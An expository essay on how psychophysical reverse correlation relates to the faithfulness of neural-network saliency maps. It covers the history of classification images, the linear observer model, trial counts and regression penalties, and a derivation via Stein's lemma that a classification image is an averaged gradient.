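# What psychophysical reverse correlation shows about the faithfulness of saliency maps

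## Decision templates, saliency maps and the meaning of faithfulness

Reverse correlation is a method from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how physical stimuli give rise to perception. An experimenter adds random noise to a picture or sound, asks a person to make a decision about it many times, and uses the noise and the answers to work out which parts of the stimulus influenced the decision. Saliency maps, sometimes called attribution maps, serve the same purpose for neural networks. They score each part of an input by its influence on the network's output, and the scores usually come from calculus rather than from an experiment.

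Suppose a person and a network are each given the same small, grainy image and have to say whether it shows a 1 or a 7. Both answer "7", but their answers don't show which pixels they relied on. The person may have used the slant of the stem rather than the more obvious horizontal bar at the top, and the network may have used something no person would look at.

Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, ran the network's half of this comparison. They trained a small image-recognition network to tell 1s from 7s, mixed pictures of the two digits with white noise (noise in which each pixel varies independently of the others), and fed the network about ten million of the mixtures. Then they sorted the noise patterns by the digit shown and the answer given, averaged each pile, and computed

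$$c = (\bar n_{1,1} + \bar n_{7,1}) - (\bar n_{1,7} + \bar n_{7,7}),$$

where the first index is the digit in the image and the second is the network's answer. The result is itself a picture. It has high values where extra brightness went with the answer "1" and low values where extra brightness went with "7". The reason it works is simple enough. Now and then the noise happens to be bright just where the bar of a 7 would lie, and an observer who relies on the bar will then say "7" a little more often than usual. One trial tells almost nothing, but over many trials the accidents add up. Borji and Lin got a faint version of the same picture even when the images contained no digit at all, only noise.

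Psychophysicists call whatever makes the decision, whether a person or a model, the *observer*. The observer's *template* is the set of weights it uses to combine the parts of the stimulus into a decision. In the simplest account, the observer multiplies each pixel by its weight, adds up the products and answers "1" if the total exceeds some criterion. *External noise* is the random variation that the experimenter adds to the stimulus and records. *Internal noise* is variation in the observer's responses to the same stimulus, which people show all the time and a trained network normally does not. The map $c$ is a *classification image*, an estimate of the template. Murray, Bennett and Sekuler's *Optimal methods for calculating classification images* describes the procedure as measuring how each pixel of external noise influences the observer's responses.

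### Where the method came from

The word "reverse" in "reverse correlation" comes from the study of nerve cells. To relate a stimulus to a cell's response, one can look ahead from the stimulus or back from the response, and both give the same result. But a nerve cell is silent most of the time, so it takes less work to start from each spike and collect the stimulus that preceded it. Ringach and Shapley (2004), in *Reverse correlation in neurophysiology*, trace the procedure to work on hearing by de Boer and Kuyper in 1968. They also describe how Erich Sutter applied it to a cat's visual cortex in 1975, using the cell's spikes to trigger a camera so that a single piece of film added up the stimuli that had come just before each spike.

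In psychophysics the method began as a graduate student's thesis project. Ahumada (2001), in *Classification Image Weights and Internal Noise Level Estimation*, recalls the 1965 plan to tape-record the noise in a tone-detection experiment and search the recordings for what made listeners report a tone. The first attempt failed because the tones were too faint to detect in the digitised tapes. The 1965 project worked after a switch to noise with a narrower bandwidth and repeated playing of the same tape to average out the listener's inconsistency. In 1971 Ahumada and Lovell replaced the tape with computer-generated sounds and fitted listeners' average ratings to the energy at each frequency. As Osses, Le Bagousse and Varnet (2025) note in *FastACI*, the greatest weight fell on the frequency of the tone, with negative weights above and below it. These negative weights mean that energy at neighbouring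 frequencies made listeners less likely to report the tone, which would not happen if they monitored only the output of one filter tuned to it.

The first visual classification image followed in 1996. Ahumada, who served as the observer, ran 1,600 trials judging whether two short horizontal lines, side by side, were level or the right one was a pixel higher. Since only the right line ever moved, an ideal observer would have put weight only there. Ahumada's map had weight on both lines, presumably because a person is never quite sure where the lines are on the screen and has to compare them. The map thus showed something about the observer that nobody could have inferred from the task alone.

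### Maps from gradients

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from the same weighted sum. If a network's score for a class were a linear function of the image, $S(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it. The weights of that function are the *gradient*, the rate at which the score changes as each pixel changes slightly. Simonyan and colleagues displayed the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel as an image. Computing the map takes one backward pass through the network, the same kind of calculation that training uses. In psychophysical terms, the map is a template for one image, valid very close to that image.

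Several variants followed, and Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, define the common ones side by side:

- Gradient times input, $x \odot \partial S/\partial x$, multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value. A pixel with the value zero always scores zero.
- Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image $\bar x$ (all black, for instance) to the actual image, and multiplies by the difference between the two: $(x-\bar x)\odot\int_0^1 \nabla S(x_t)\,dt$, where $\nabla S$ is the gradient and $x_t = (1-t)\,\bar x + t\,x$ is the point reached after a fraction $t$ of the way.
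- SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many noisy copies of the image, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \nabla S(x+g_i)$, where each $g_i$ is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise.
- Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network. What comes out is no longer the derivative of the network's output.

Each of them would produce a different picture for the noisy 7. To judge which one is right, we need to know what makes a map right.

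### Three meanings of a faithful map

A saliency map is *faithful* to the degree that it shows what the model's decision depends on. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) finds that researchers have tested faithfulness in "several inequivalent ways". Three ideas in particular are often confused with one another.

One test of faithfulness is whether the map changes when the model changes. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of a function with two inputs, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Its gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so any change to the weights shows up in the map. An edge detector, an old image-processing routine that traces the contours in a picture, uses no model, yet its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps. An edge map of the noisy 7 would stay the same if the trained network were replaced with an untrained one. A map that fails this test is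 useless as an explanation of the model, but Sarpong and Commey are right that passing is necessary but not sufficient.

A more demanding idea is that the map should predict how the decision responds to changes of the input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) has a formal version: the scores must predict the observed effects of a stated family of interventions, within a stated tolerance, and the model must have met inputs of that kind in training. A common measure of the error is *infidelity*,

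$$\mathbb{E}_I\big[(I^{\top}\phi - (f(x) - f(x-I)))^2\big].$$

Here $I$ is a random change to the input, $I^{\top}\phi$ is its effect as predicted by the map $\phi$, and the remaining term is its actual effect.

How faithful a saliency map appears then depends on which changes one tries. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested saliency methods on a network that classifies breast MRI scans. They removed the highest-scoring patches of each scan first and recorded how fast the network's confidence fell, so a lower score meant a better map. When they painted the patches an extreme black, the best method scored 0.346 and a random order of patches scored 0.355. When they kept the same network and maps but cut the patches out of the network's internal computation instead, the best methods scored 0.336 and the random order 0.512. Poolpol and colleagues attribute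 the poor separation under black paint to images unlike anything the network had learned from, which seems likely.

The remaining idea is that the map should mark inputs that carry information about the right answer. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) say that a method has the statistical association property if it gives non-zero scores only to inputs that are statistically associated with the correct answer. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) defines important features the same way. Someone who hopes to learn from a network which patch of tissue indicates cancer relies on this property, usually without saying so.

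A two-input example from Haufe and colleagues, adapted here to the digits, shows how these ideas differ. Let the right answer be $y = 1$ for a 7 and $y = -1$ for a 1. A pixel in the bar has the value $x_1 = y - s$, where $s$ is a shadow that varies from image to image and is unrelated to the digit. A pixel in the corner shows only the shadow, so $x_2 = s$. The best possible network adds the two pixels to get $f = x_1 + x_2 = y$, which is always correct, and its gradient is $(1, 1)$.

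This map changes with the model, since other weights would give another gradient. It also predicts the response. Brighten the corner pixel alone by 0.5 and the output rises by 0.5, exactly as the map implies. Yet it gives the corner as much importance as the bar, and the corner on its own says nothing about which digit is there. The corner pixel is a *suppressor variable*, an input that is uninformative by itself but helps the model to cancel noise in another input. (The left-hand line in Ahumada's experiment did a similar job.)

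Another possible map shows how strongly each pixel correlates with the right answer across the training images. It marks the bar and leaves the corner blank, so it has the statistical association property. But it would be the same for any network, and it wrongly implies that changing the corner pixel doesn't affect the output.

A map can also change with the model and still predict badly what happens when an input is removed. Sarpong and Commey take the function $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$, where the gradient is about 0.034. The gradient changes if the 5 is replaced by another number, as it should, and it predicts the effect of a very small change in $x$ well. But setting $x$ to zero, which is what removing the input would usually mean, lowers the output by 0.993, about thirty times the drop predicted from the gradient. The gradient is small because the function has levelled off at $x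 = 1$. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero returns the full 0.993.

Of these ideas, predicting the response is the closest to what a decision depends on, and it is what reverse correlation measures. If an experimenter adds independent noise to the bar pixel and the corner pixel, the network's answers will depend equally on both, and the classification image will be proportional to $(1, 1)$, like the gradient. A map that predicts responses correctly for every model must also differ between two models that respond differently. Whether an input carries information about the right answer is a separate question, which depends on the data as much as the model. But even the predicted response depends on how the input is varied. If the experimenter had varied the shadow itself, the two pixels would have changed in opposite directions and the output would have stayed the same.

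Testing whether a map is faithful is different from checking whether it highlights the part of the image that a person would point to. A network may rely on the background, and then, as *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) observes, a faithful map will score badly against a human-drawn box around the object.

### Ten million trials or ten thousand

Reverse correlation and saliency maps were developed under very different conditions. Anyone with a network's weights can compute its gradient exactly and test the network on as many inputs as they like. Borji and Lin ran a million small noise images through a large network in about two minutes on one graphics processor.

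Experiments on people yield far fewer trials because people respond more slowly. In *Using auditory classification images for the identification of fine acoustic cues*, Varnet, Knoblauch and colleagues (2013) had three listeners tell "aba" from "ada" in noise, 10,000 times each. This took each listener about three hours, spread over as much as a week because very noisy sounds are tiring. At that pace, the ten million trials of the digit experiment would take 3,000 hours. Varnet and colleagues wanted to estimate a map of 1,380 weights from these two-choice answers, so they had about seven answers per weight, some of them caused by internal noise. They expected a plain fit to be too noisy to decipher. Their trial count was not unusually low, since *Classification images aid understanding of visual task performance and diagnosis* gives 2,000 trials as a typical minimum for simple visual tasks.

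Psychophysicists therefore had to learn to draw conclusions from weak evidence. *Classification images* (Murray, 2011), a review of the first fifteen years of work in vision, lists among the main advances better ways of weighting the trials, statistical tests, and prior assumptions that reduce the number of quantities to estimate. Other experimenters changed the stimulus. In studies of how people picture faces, placing a blurred face under the noise reduced the number of trials needed from thousands to several hundred, according to *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces*, though such a base image must also influence what the map can show.

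A gradient has no sampling error, so computing one doesn't force anyone to check whether a bright patch arose by chance. Computing it also requires the network's weights. Someone who can only submit inputs and read the outputs is in much the same position as a psychophysicist, though they can run more trials on a network than on a person. They can still use classification images, since, as Borji and Lin point out, the method works on any system that responds to a stimulus.

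## How noise and responses yield a template

The linear observer takes only two lines to write down. On each trial it receives a stimulus $g = s_k + n$, where $s_k$ is one of two pictures ($k = 0$ or $1$) and $n$ is the external noise, a list of $m$ random numbers, one for each pixel. It then computes a decision variable

$$d = w\cdot g + \varepsilon$$

and answers 1 if $d$ exceeds a criterion $b$, and 0 otherwise. Here $w$ is the template, and the dot product $w\cdot g$ is the weighted sum of the pixels. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is internal noise, a fresh random number with a mean of zero on every trial.

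To keep the algebra short, Ahumada chooses units in which each pixel of the external noise has a variance of 1 and the squared weights of the template add up to 1. Nothing is lost by this, since multiplying the template, the internal noise and the criterion by the same positive number leaves every answer unchanged. In these units the external noise adds a variance of exactly 1 to $d$. If the internal noise adds $\gamma^2$, the share that comes from the external noise is $\alpha^2 = 1/(1+\gamma^2)$. (Experimenters can estimate $\gamma$ by presenting the same noisy stimulus more than once and counting how often the answers agree.)

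### An observer with three pixels

Take an observer who sees only three pixels and has the template $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$. The observer relies most on the first pixel, somewhat less on the second, and ignores the third. Suppose for now that the stimuli contain only noise, that the observer has no internal noise, and that the observer says "yes" whenever $d$ is above zero, which happens half the time.

The experimenter, who knows none of this, averages the recorded noise separately for "yes" and "no" responses, then subtracts the "no" average from the "yes" average.

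The decision variable $d$ follows a standard normal distribution, whose positive half has an average of $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80. So $d$ averages 0.80 in the "yes" pile and −0.80 in the "no" pile, a difference of 1.60. The expected difference between the two piles' average noise is therefore 1.60 times the template, or about $(1.28, 0.96, 0)$.

If we now add internal noise as large as the external noise, so that $\gamma = 1$, some answers flip and their noise fields move to the other pile. This shrinks the expected difference at every pixel by the same factor, $\alpha = 1/\sqrt 2$, to $(0.90, 0.68, 0)$. The first two pixels are still in the ratio 4 to 3 and the third is still zero, so internal noise makes the map fainter without changing its shape.

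Accuracy alone cannot separate the effect of the template from that of internal noise. An observer's efficiency is the squared ratio of its sensitivity to that of an ideal observer. Ahumada writes it as $\alpha^2\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the observer's template and the ideal one. If the two pictures differ only in the first pixel, the ideal template is $(1, 0, 0)$, and our observer has $\rho = 0.8$. With $\gamma = 1$, its efficiency is $0.5 \times 0.64 = 0.32$. An observer with a perfect template and about twice as much internal variance would have the same efficiency.

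### Why the average is proportional to the template

The example worked because the average noise in each pile was a multiple of the template. To see why this holds for any number of pixels, split the noise into the part that lies along the template and everything else:

$$n = (w\cdot n)\,w + n_\perp .$$

The answer depends on the noise only through the single number $w\cdot n$. The remainder, $n_\perp$, contributes nothing to the decision variable, because its dot product with the template is zero. And in white Gaussian noise $n_\perp$ is statistically independent of $w\cdot n$, so sorting the trials by answer does nothing to it on average. It had a mean of zero before the sorting and still has one afterwards. What survives is

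$$\mathbb{E}[\,n \mid k, R\,] = v_{k,R}\;w ,$$

where $R$ is the answer and $v_{k,R}$ is the average of $w\cdot n$ over the trials on which picture $k$ led to answer $R$. Ahumada reaches the same result by rotating the noise so that its first coordinate lies along the template.

Recovering the template this way relies on the noise being both white and Gaussian. If the noise in neighbouring pixels is correlated, the averages give the template blurred by those correlations. If the noise isn't Gaussian, $n_\perp$ may not be independent of the answer, even when the pixels are independent. Suppose the noise in each pixel is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Our observer without internal noise then adds $\pm 0.8$ and $\pm 0.6$, and the total always has the sign of the first pixel. The expected map is $(2, 0, 0)$, with zero for the second pixel, although the observer gives that pixel three quarters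 of the weight of the first.

Internal noise reduces this effect, and so does having more pixels, because a sum of many small independent terms is nearly Gaussian whatever their individual distributions. But it is a real problem in hearing, where Varnet and colleagues wanted to map the noise's power at each time and frequency, and power has a skewed distribution.

The derivation also assumes that the observer forms a weighted sum of the pixels. If the observer combines them in another way, the average noise may not correspond to any single template.

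### Four bins and how to weight them

Real experiments usually include a signal on some trials, so the trials fall into four bins, one for each combination of stimulus (signal or no signal) and answer ("yes" or "no"). The table shows the expected noise averages for the same three-pixel template when the observer is right 75% of the time on each stimulus and has no internal noise.

| Target | Answer | Share of the trials with that stimulus | Expected average noise |
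|---|---|---|---|
| absent | no | 75% | (−0.34, −0.25, 0) |
| absent | yes | 25% | (1.02, 0.76, 0) |
| present | yes | 75% | (0.34, 0.25, 0) |
| present | no | 25% | (−1.02, −0.76, 0) |

All four are multiples of the template, but the errors give a signal three times as strong as the correct answers. When a target is present, the noise may have little influence on a "yes" response, but the observer usually misses the target only if the noise is unfavourable.

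Ahumada noticed this in practice before working out the theory. The error images in the first visual experiments looked clearer than the others, which prompted the choice to combine averages of the bins rather than sums. Using $a_{k,R}$ for the average noise in a bin, the rule was

$$\hat w = (a_{0,1} - a_{0,0}) + (a_{1,1} - a_{1,0}),$$

which is also what Borji and Lin computed for their digits. Ahumada admits that the decision was arbitrary at the time.

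It turned out to be a good one. To get the least noisy estimate, each noise field should count in proportion to the strength of the signal it is expected to carry, which in the linear model is

$$|v_{k,R}| = \alpha\,\frac{\varphi(Z(p_{k,R}))}{p_{k,R}} .$$

Here $p_{k,R}$ is the proportion of trials with stimulus $k$ that led to answer $R$, $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve, and $Z$ converts a proportion into a position on that curve. Each error in the table should therefore count three times as much as each correct answer. But there are only a third as many errors, so the two bins have equal total weight. The proportion in the denominator always cancels this way, and within one stimulus the best estimate is the difference between the two averages.

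The weights can differ between stimuli. The difference image for stimulus $k$ should get the weight $N_k\,\varphi(Z(p_k))$, where $N_k$ is the number of trials with that stimulus and $p_k$ is its error rate. Suppose an observer sees equal numbers of trials with and without a target, and makes errors on 10% of those with one and 40% of those without. The difference image from the trials without a target should then get 2.2 times the weight of the other. Equal weights would still give an unbiased estimate, but they would waste about 14% of the trials. When the error rates are equal, as they roughly were in the first visual experiment, the original rule is already optimal. Murray, Bennett and Sekuler's paper on optimal methods treats the same problem of weighting the bins.

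To combine maps from several people, Ahumada multiplies each person's map by $\alpha$ as well, so that the more consistent observers count for more.

### The number of trials

If the observer says "yes" half the time, each pile holds $N/2$ trials. A pixel's values have a variance of about 1, so their average over one pile has a variance of about $2/N$, and the difference between the two piles' averages has a variance of about $4/N$. The standard error of each pixel in the map is therefore about $2/\sqrt N$. After 100 trials it is about 0.2, so the expected values of the first two pixels in the small example, 1.28 and 0.96, are both more than four standard errors above zero.

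Larger images are much harder. Consider a picture of 64 by 64 pixels and an observer who weights all 4,096 of them equally. The squared weights must still add up to 1, so each weight is only 1/64, and the expected value of each pixel in the map is $1.60/64$, or 0.025. For this to equal two standard errors we need

$$\frac{4}{\sqrt N} = 0.025, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N \approx 26{,}000 .$$

In general, an even template over $m$ pixels needs about $2\pi m(1+\gamma^2)$ trials. If the internal noise is as large as the external noise, the number doubles from about 26,000 to more than 51,000. These trials bring only the *expected* value of a pixel to two standard errors, so in any one experiment about half the pixels will fall below that level by chance.

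The number of trials needed also depends on accuracy, because an observer who is nearly always right provides few informative trials. The same map needs about 30,000 trials at 75% correct, 48,000 at 90% and 228,000 at 99%. This is one reason Varnet and colleagues adjusted the loudness of the speech throughout their experiment to keep listeners at about 75% correct. They wanted the noise to mislead listeners fairly often, but not so much that they answered at random.

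These totals far exceed the 2,000 trials typical for simple visual tasks, but a map can contain plenty of information even when no single pixel does. After 2,000 trials without internal noise, each pixel of the even template would lie only about half a standard error from zero on average. The whole map would still have a correlation of about 0.5 with the true template.

Averaging neighbouring pixels reveals this information. If we replace each block of 8 by 8 pixels with its average, the standard error falls by a factor of eight and the expected value stays the same. About 400 trials are then enough to bring each block to two standard errors. This assumes that neighbouring weights are alike. If the true weights alternated between positive and negative from one pixel to the next, averaging would cancel them out.

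Most ways of using fewer trials rest on an assumption of this kind. Ahumada smoothed the first visual map before marking the weights that differed significantly from zero. *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* (2014) describes filtering maps to remove detail much finer than the finest at which the observers' weights still seemed to differ from zero. Another option is to estimate fewer weights. In the 1975 tone-detection experiment, Ahumada's group divided each sound into just 25 regions of time and frequency. When Osses and colleagues repeated it with 3,200 trials per listener, they had 128 trials for every weight, and a simple correlation was enough. Their four listeners gave positive weight to noise at the tone's frequency during and after the tone, as in 1975, but also just before it, as if they were anticipating the tone.

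### From averages to regression

The averages treat each pixel separately. Knoblauch and Maloney proposed in 2008 to fit all the weights together with a *generalized linear model*, a form of regression suited to yes-or-no answers. Varnet and colleagues, whose team included Knoblauch, derive it directly from the linear observer. If the internal noise is Gaussian, the probability of answering 1 to picture $k$ with noise $n$ is

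$$P(R = 1) = \Phi(\beta\cdot n + c_k),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The constant $c_k$ absorbs the criterion and the effect of the picture itself. The fitted weights $\beta$ are the classification image, and for a linear observer they equal $w/\gamma$, the template in units of the internal noise. In the three-pixel example with $\gamma = 1$, the regression should return $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$, whereas the difference between the averages comes out at $(0.90, 0.68, 0)$. The two maps have the same shape and differ only in scale.

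The computer finds the weights that make the observed answers most probable. Unlike averaging, this procedure doesn't need Gaussian noise in the stimulus, so it suits measurements of sound power. But the answers must be somewhat unpredictable. If a linear observer has no internal noise, a large enough multiple of $w$ predicts every answer correctly, and doubling the weights always improves the fit further, so no finite weights are best. This can be a problem for trained networks.

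A regression also predicts the answer on every trial, so an experimenter can test the map on answers that were not used to fit it. *Estimating predictive stimulus features from psychophysical data* (2010) applies this idea to decisions about human faces, using logistic regression, which is closely related to the model above. The resulting template is a direction in the space of possible stimuli, so experimenters can make new test stimuli by moving a face along that direction.

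Regression alone, though, does little to reduce the number of trials needed. Osses and colleagues give an example with 4,000 trials and 5,504 weights. With more weights than answers, a model can fit chance patterns in those trials as easily as the listener's strategy, a problem called *overfitting*. As *A Psychophysical Imaging Method Evidencing Auditory Cue Extraction during Speech Perception* (2015) explains, such a model matches the answers it was fitted to but fails on new sounds. Plain regression works well when there are few weights and they belong to independent features. Osses and colleagues cite, for example, an experiment on French word boundaries with 16 weights and 800 answers per listener.

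### Penalties as assumptions about the template

The usual remedy is to add a penalty for templates that seem implausible. Instead of just maximising the likelihood $L$ (the probability of the observed answers given the weights), Varnet and colleagues in effect minimise

$$-\log L(\beta, c) + \lambda_1\,\beta^{\top} L_1\beta + \lambda_2\,\beta^{\top} L_2\beta .$$

The matrices $L_1$ and $L_2$ record which weights are neighbours in time and in frequency, and each penalty grows with the squared differences between neighbours. A jagged map therefore has to fit the answers much better than a smooth one to be selected, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much better. In Bayesian terms, the penalty is a *prior*, which specifies how probable each template is before any data are collected.

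Researchers choose the strength of the penalty by *cross-validation*. They fit the map to nine tenths of the trials, predict the answers in the remaining tenth, repeat this until every tenth has been predicted, and keep the strength that predicts best. For one of the listeners who told "aba" from "ada", prediction accuracy ranged from 49% to 53% across penalty strengths. The map overfitted and predicted at chance when the penalty was weak. With a very strong penalty, it went flat and always predicted the same answer, which is right 52% of the time for a listener who says "aba" on 52% of trials. The best map beat a constant guess by about one percentage point.

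That margin is thin, but the predictions used only the noise and left out which syllable had been played, which mostly determines a listener's answer. The maps also made sense. Their largest weights fell where the second *formant*, a resonance of the vocal tract, changes frequency between the vowel and the consonant. Experiments with synthetic speech had already identified this cue in the 1950s. A simulated observer whose template was the difference between the two recordings produced a very different map, with its weight on the first formant, so the listeners' maps did not simply reflect the acoustics of the recordings.

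The listeners also gave weight to the second formant at the end of the first "a", even though that vowel was the same recording in both stimuli and so couldn't help them tell the two apart.

The three listeners' maps were fitted with different penalty strengths, which is why one looks smoother than the others. When several strengths predicted about equally well, Varnet and colleagues chose the smoother map. The apparent width of a cue in such a map therefore depends partly on the fitting procedure.

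### What the 2025 toolbox comparison found

FastACI, the open-source toolbox of Osses and colleagues, collects these methods for hearing experiments. It records the random seed for every noise sample so that researchers can regenerate the exact sounds later, and it can replace the human listener with a computer model of the ear. It also rescales each part of the noise to the same variability before the analysis. Without this step, the fade at the start and end of a recording leaves less noise there, and the map shows small weights at both ends whether or not the listener used them.

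The toolbox also offers a penalty that assumes most of the map is empty. With this option, the toolbox builds the map from smooth blobs and penalises the sum of their absolute weights, which sets most of the weights to exactly zero. The assumption suits consonants, whose cues occupy short stretches of time and narrow bands of frequency. It would be wrong for an observer who spread weight thinly over the whole stimulus.

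To compare the methods, Osses and colleagues reanalysed data from 12 people who had each done 4,000 trials of the "aba"/"ada" task in each of three kinds of noise. A common way to measure progress is to correlate the map from the first few hundred trials with the map from all of them. Varnet and colleagues used this correlation to conclude that about 6,000 trials were enough. But it must reach 1 once all the trials are included, even if the final map is wrong. Osses and colleagues added a *cue-to-noise ratio*, which divides the average squared weight where the second formant changes by the average squared weight in a silent stretch where no cue should exist.

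With fewer than roughly 2,400 trials, only the simple correlation method gave usable maps, because cross-validation couldn't select a penalty. With more trials, the smoothness penalty doubled the cue-to-noise ratio, and the blob penalty raised it by a factor of 12 or more. That factor probably overstates the blob penalty's advantage, because setting weak weights to zero shrinks the ratio's denominator almost by design. Still, both penalties clearly improved on the simple method at these trial counts, so they are most useful to someone who already has a few thousand trials.

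Changing the noise reduced the number of trials that had to be collected. Alongside white noise, the listeners had heard "bump" noise, which has the same average spectrum but larger random swings in loudness. With the simple correlation method, about 1,200 trials in bump noise gave the same cue-to-noise ratio as 4,000 in white noise. The larger swings caused more of the systematic mistakes that the method relies on. Duwell and Greenberg (2025), in *Psychophysical Reverse Correlation Experiments are Accelerated via Novel Tailored Noise Generation*, pursue the same goal in vision.

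The choice of noise can affect the map as well as the number of trials. In bump noise, the listeners gave more weight to the moment when a consonant is released with a small burst of sound. Osses and colleagues suspect the bumps were easy to mistake for such bursts.

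## Why a classification image is an averaged gradient

A linear observer applies the same template to every stimulus, and reverse correlation recovers that template. A trained network usually has no single template, because its gradient changes from one image to the next. Reverse correlation still yields a map for such a network, and Stein's lemma shows that this map is the average of the network's gradients over the noisy images.

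Write $f(x)$ for the observer's response to an image $x$. The response may be a class score, the probability of a "yes", or just 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Now add Gaussian noise $n$ to the image, independent in each pixel, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. If $f$ has no sudden jumps, then

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,n\,f(x+n)\,\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\nabla f(x+n)\,\big].$$

The left side is a reverse-correlation estimate. The experimenter multiplies each noise pattern by the response to it, averages the products and divides by the variance of the noise, without needing access to the observer's internal workings. The right side is SmoothGrad with an unlimited number of noisy copies of the input.

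### Deriving the lemma

Start with one pixel. The Gaussian density $p(n)$ is proportional to $e^{-n^2/2\sigma^2}$, so its slope is $p'(n) = -(n/\sigma^2)\,p(n)$. Multiplying the density by $n/\sigma^2$ is therefore the same as differentiating it and changing the sign. Integration by parts then moves the derivative from the density to the response:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\int n\,f(x+n)\,p(n)\,dn = -\int f(x+n)\,p'(n)\,dn = \int f'(x+n)\,p(n)\,dn .$$

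The boundary terms vanish because the Gaussian density falls to zero faster than any ordinary response grows. The proof extends to many pixels by applying the same steps to each pixel with the others held fixed, then averaging over the others.

If the observer says "yes" on a proportion $P$ of the trials, the average "yes" noise minus the average "no" noise from the previous section equals $\mathbb{E}[n f(x+n)]$ divided by $P(1-P)$. That divisor is the same for every pixel, so the difference and the expectation differ only in scale. The derivation does not require a linear observer. For a linear observer, the gradient has the same direction everywhere, so averaging it returns the template.

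Noise that isn't Gaussian needs a different multiplier. *Learning CNN Filters via Generalized Stein's Method* (2026) includes a short proof that the identity holds for any suitably smooth density $P(n)$ if $-\nabla P/P$ replaces $n/\sigma^2$. The proof doesn't cover the +1 or −1 noise that gave misleading results in the three-pixel experiment, because that noise has no density to differentiate.

### The published versions

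Two machine-learning papers arrived at this result through LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). To explain a network's classification of an image, LIME divides the image into patches and makes many copies, each with a random selection of patches replaced by a plain reference colour. It records the network's output for each copy and fits a linear regression that predicts the output from which patches are present. The regression gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and its coefficients are the patches' scores.

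Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, studied a simpler variant, C-LIME. It adds Gaussian noise to the input values themselves, weights all the samples equally and fits an ordinary linear regression. They proved that C-LIME and SmoothGrad both converge to

$$\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}\big(a, f(a)\big),$$

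where $a$ is the noisy input and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the noise. With independent noise this is the left side of Stein's lemma. With correlated noise, $\Sigma^{-1}$ removes the blur that the correlations would otherwise leave in the average.

*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) states the identity in the form given above, as Proposition B.4. It adds that the map approaches the plain gradient as $\sigma$ goes to zero.

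Neither paper cites any psychophysics, although Ahumada had been relating noise to listeners' answers since the 1960s. Borji and Lin knew both fields but connected them differently. They describe classification images, and the averages physiologists compute from nerve spikes, as estimates of the terms in a low-order polynomial approximation to the observer.

### Three small examples

The table applies both sides of the identity to functions of a single input.

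| Response | Input | Noise $\sigma$ | Gradient at the input | Reverse correlation | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x + 0.1\sin(100x)$ | 0 | 0.1 | 11 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $\min(x, 1)$ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 1 if $x > 1$, otherwise 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |

The first function is a straight line with a fine ripple on it. The ripple changes the output by at most 0.1, but it is so steep that the gradient at zero is $1 + 10 = 11$. Under noise of 0.1, the noisy copies of the input land on rising and falling parts of the ripple about equally often, so the ripple adds only $10e^{-50}$ to the average gradient. The average is therefore almost exactly 1, the slope of the underlying line, and it predicts the effect of a large change in the input far more accurately than the gradient at zero does. Raising $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.95, whereas the average gradient predicts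 1 and the gradient at zero predicts 11.

The second function is flat from $x = 1$ on, so its gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, much like that of the levelled-off function in the opening section. Unit noise pushes the input below 1 on 16% of trials. The gradient is 1 on those trials and 0 on the rest, so the average is 0.16.

In the third example, the observer answers "yes" whenever the input exceeds 1, and the two methods no longer agree. SmoothGrad returns zero no matter how many copies it uses, because the function is flat on both sides of the threshold and no copy lands exactly on it. Reverse correlation returns 0.24 because noise below −1 turns the answer into "no", which leaves the noise on the "yes" trials slightly positive on average.

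The value 0.24 is the gradient of the *smoothed response*,

$$f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x+n)] = \int f(u)\,p(u-x)\,du .$$

For the yes/no observer, $f_\sigma(x)$ is the probability of a "yes" after noise is added to the input. At $x = 2$, this probability is 0.84 and its slope is 0.24. Because $x$ appears only inside the density in the integral, we can differentiate $f_\sigma$ without differentiating $f$, which gives the left side of Stein's lemma. Reverse correlation always estimates the gradient of the smoothed response, whereas SmoothGrad does so only if the response has no jumps.

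Agarwal and colleagues require only that the derivative exist almost everywhere, which is slightly too weak a condition for their theorem. The yes/no function meets this condition, yet the theorem fails for it. This matters little for their own use of the theorem, because the scores of ordinary networks have no jumps. But a network's final decision does jump, as does any other response given only as a label.

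Researchers who train controllers in simulation have run into the same problem. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022) reports that averaged gradients are biased when the simulated outcome can jump, while averages of noise multiplied by outcome remain unbiased but are often much more variable. Reinforcement learning researchers call the second estimate REINFORCE, as *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026) notes.

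### The noise level determines what the map measures

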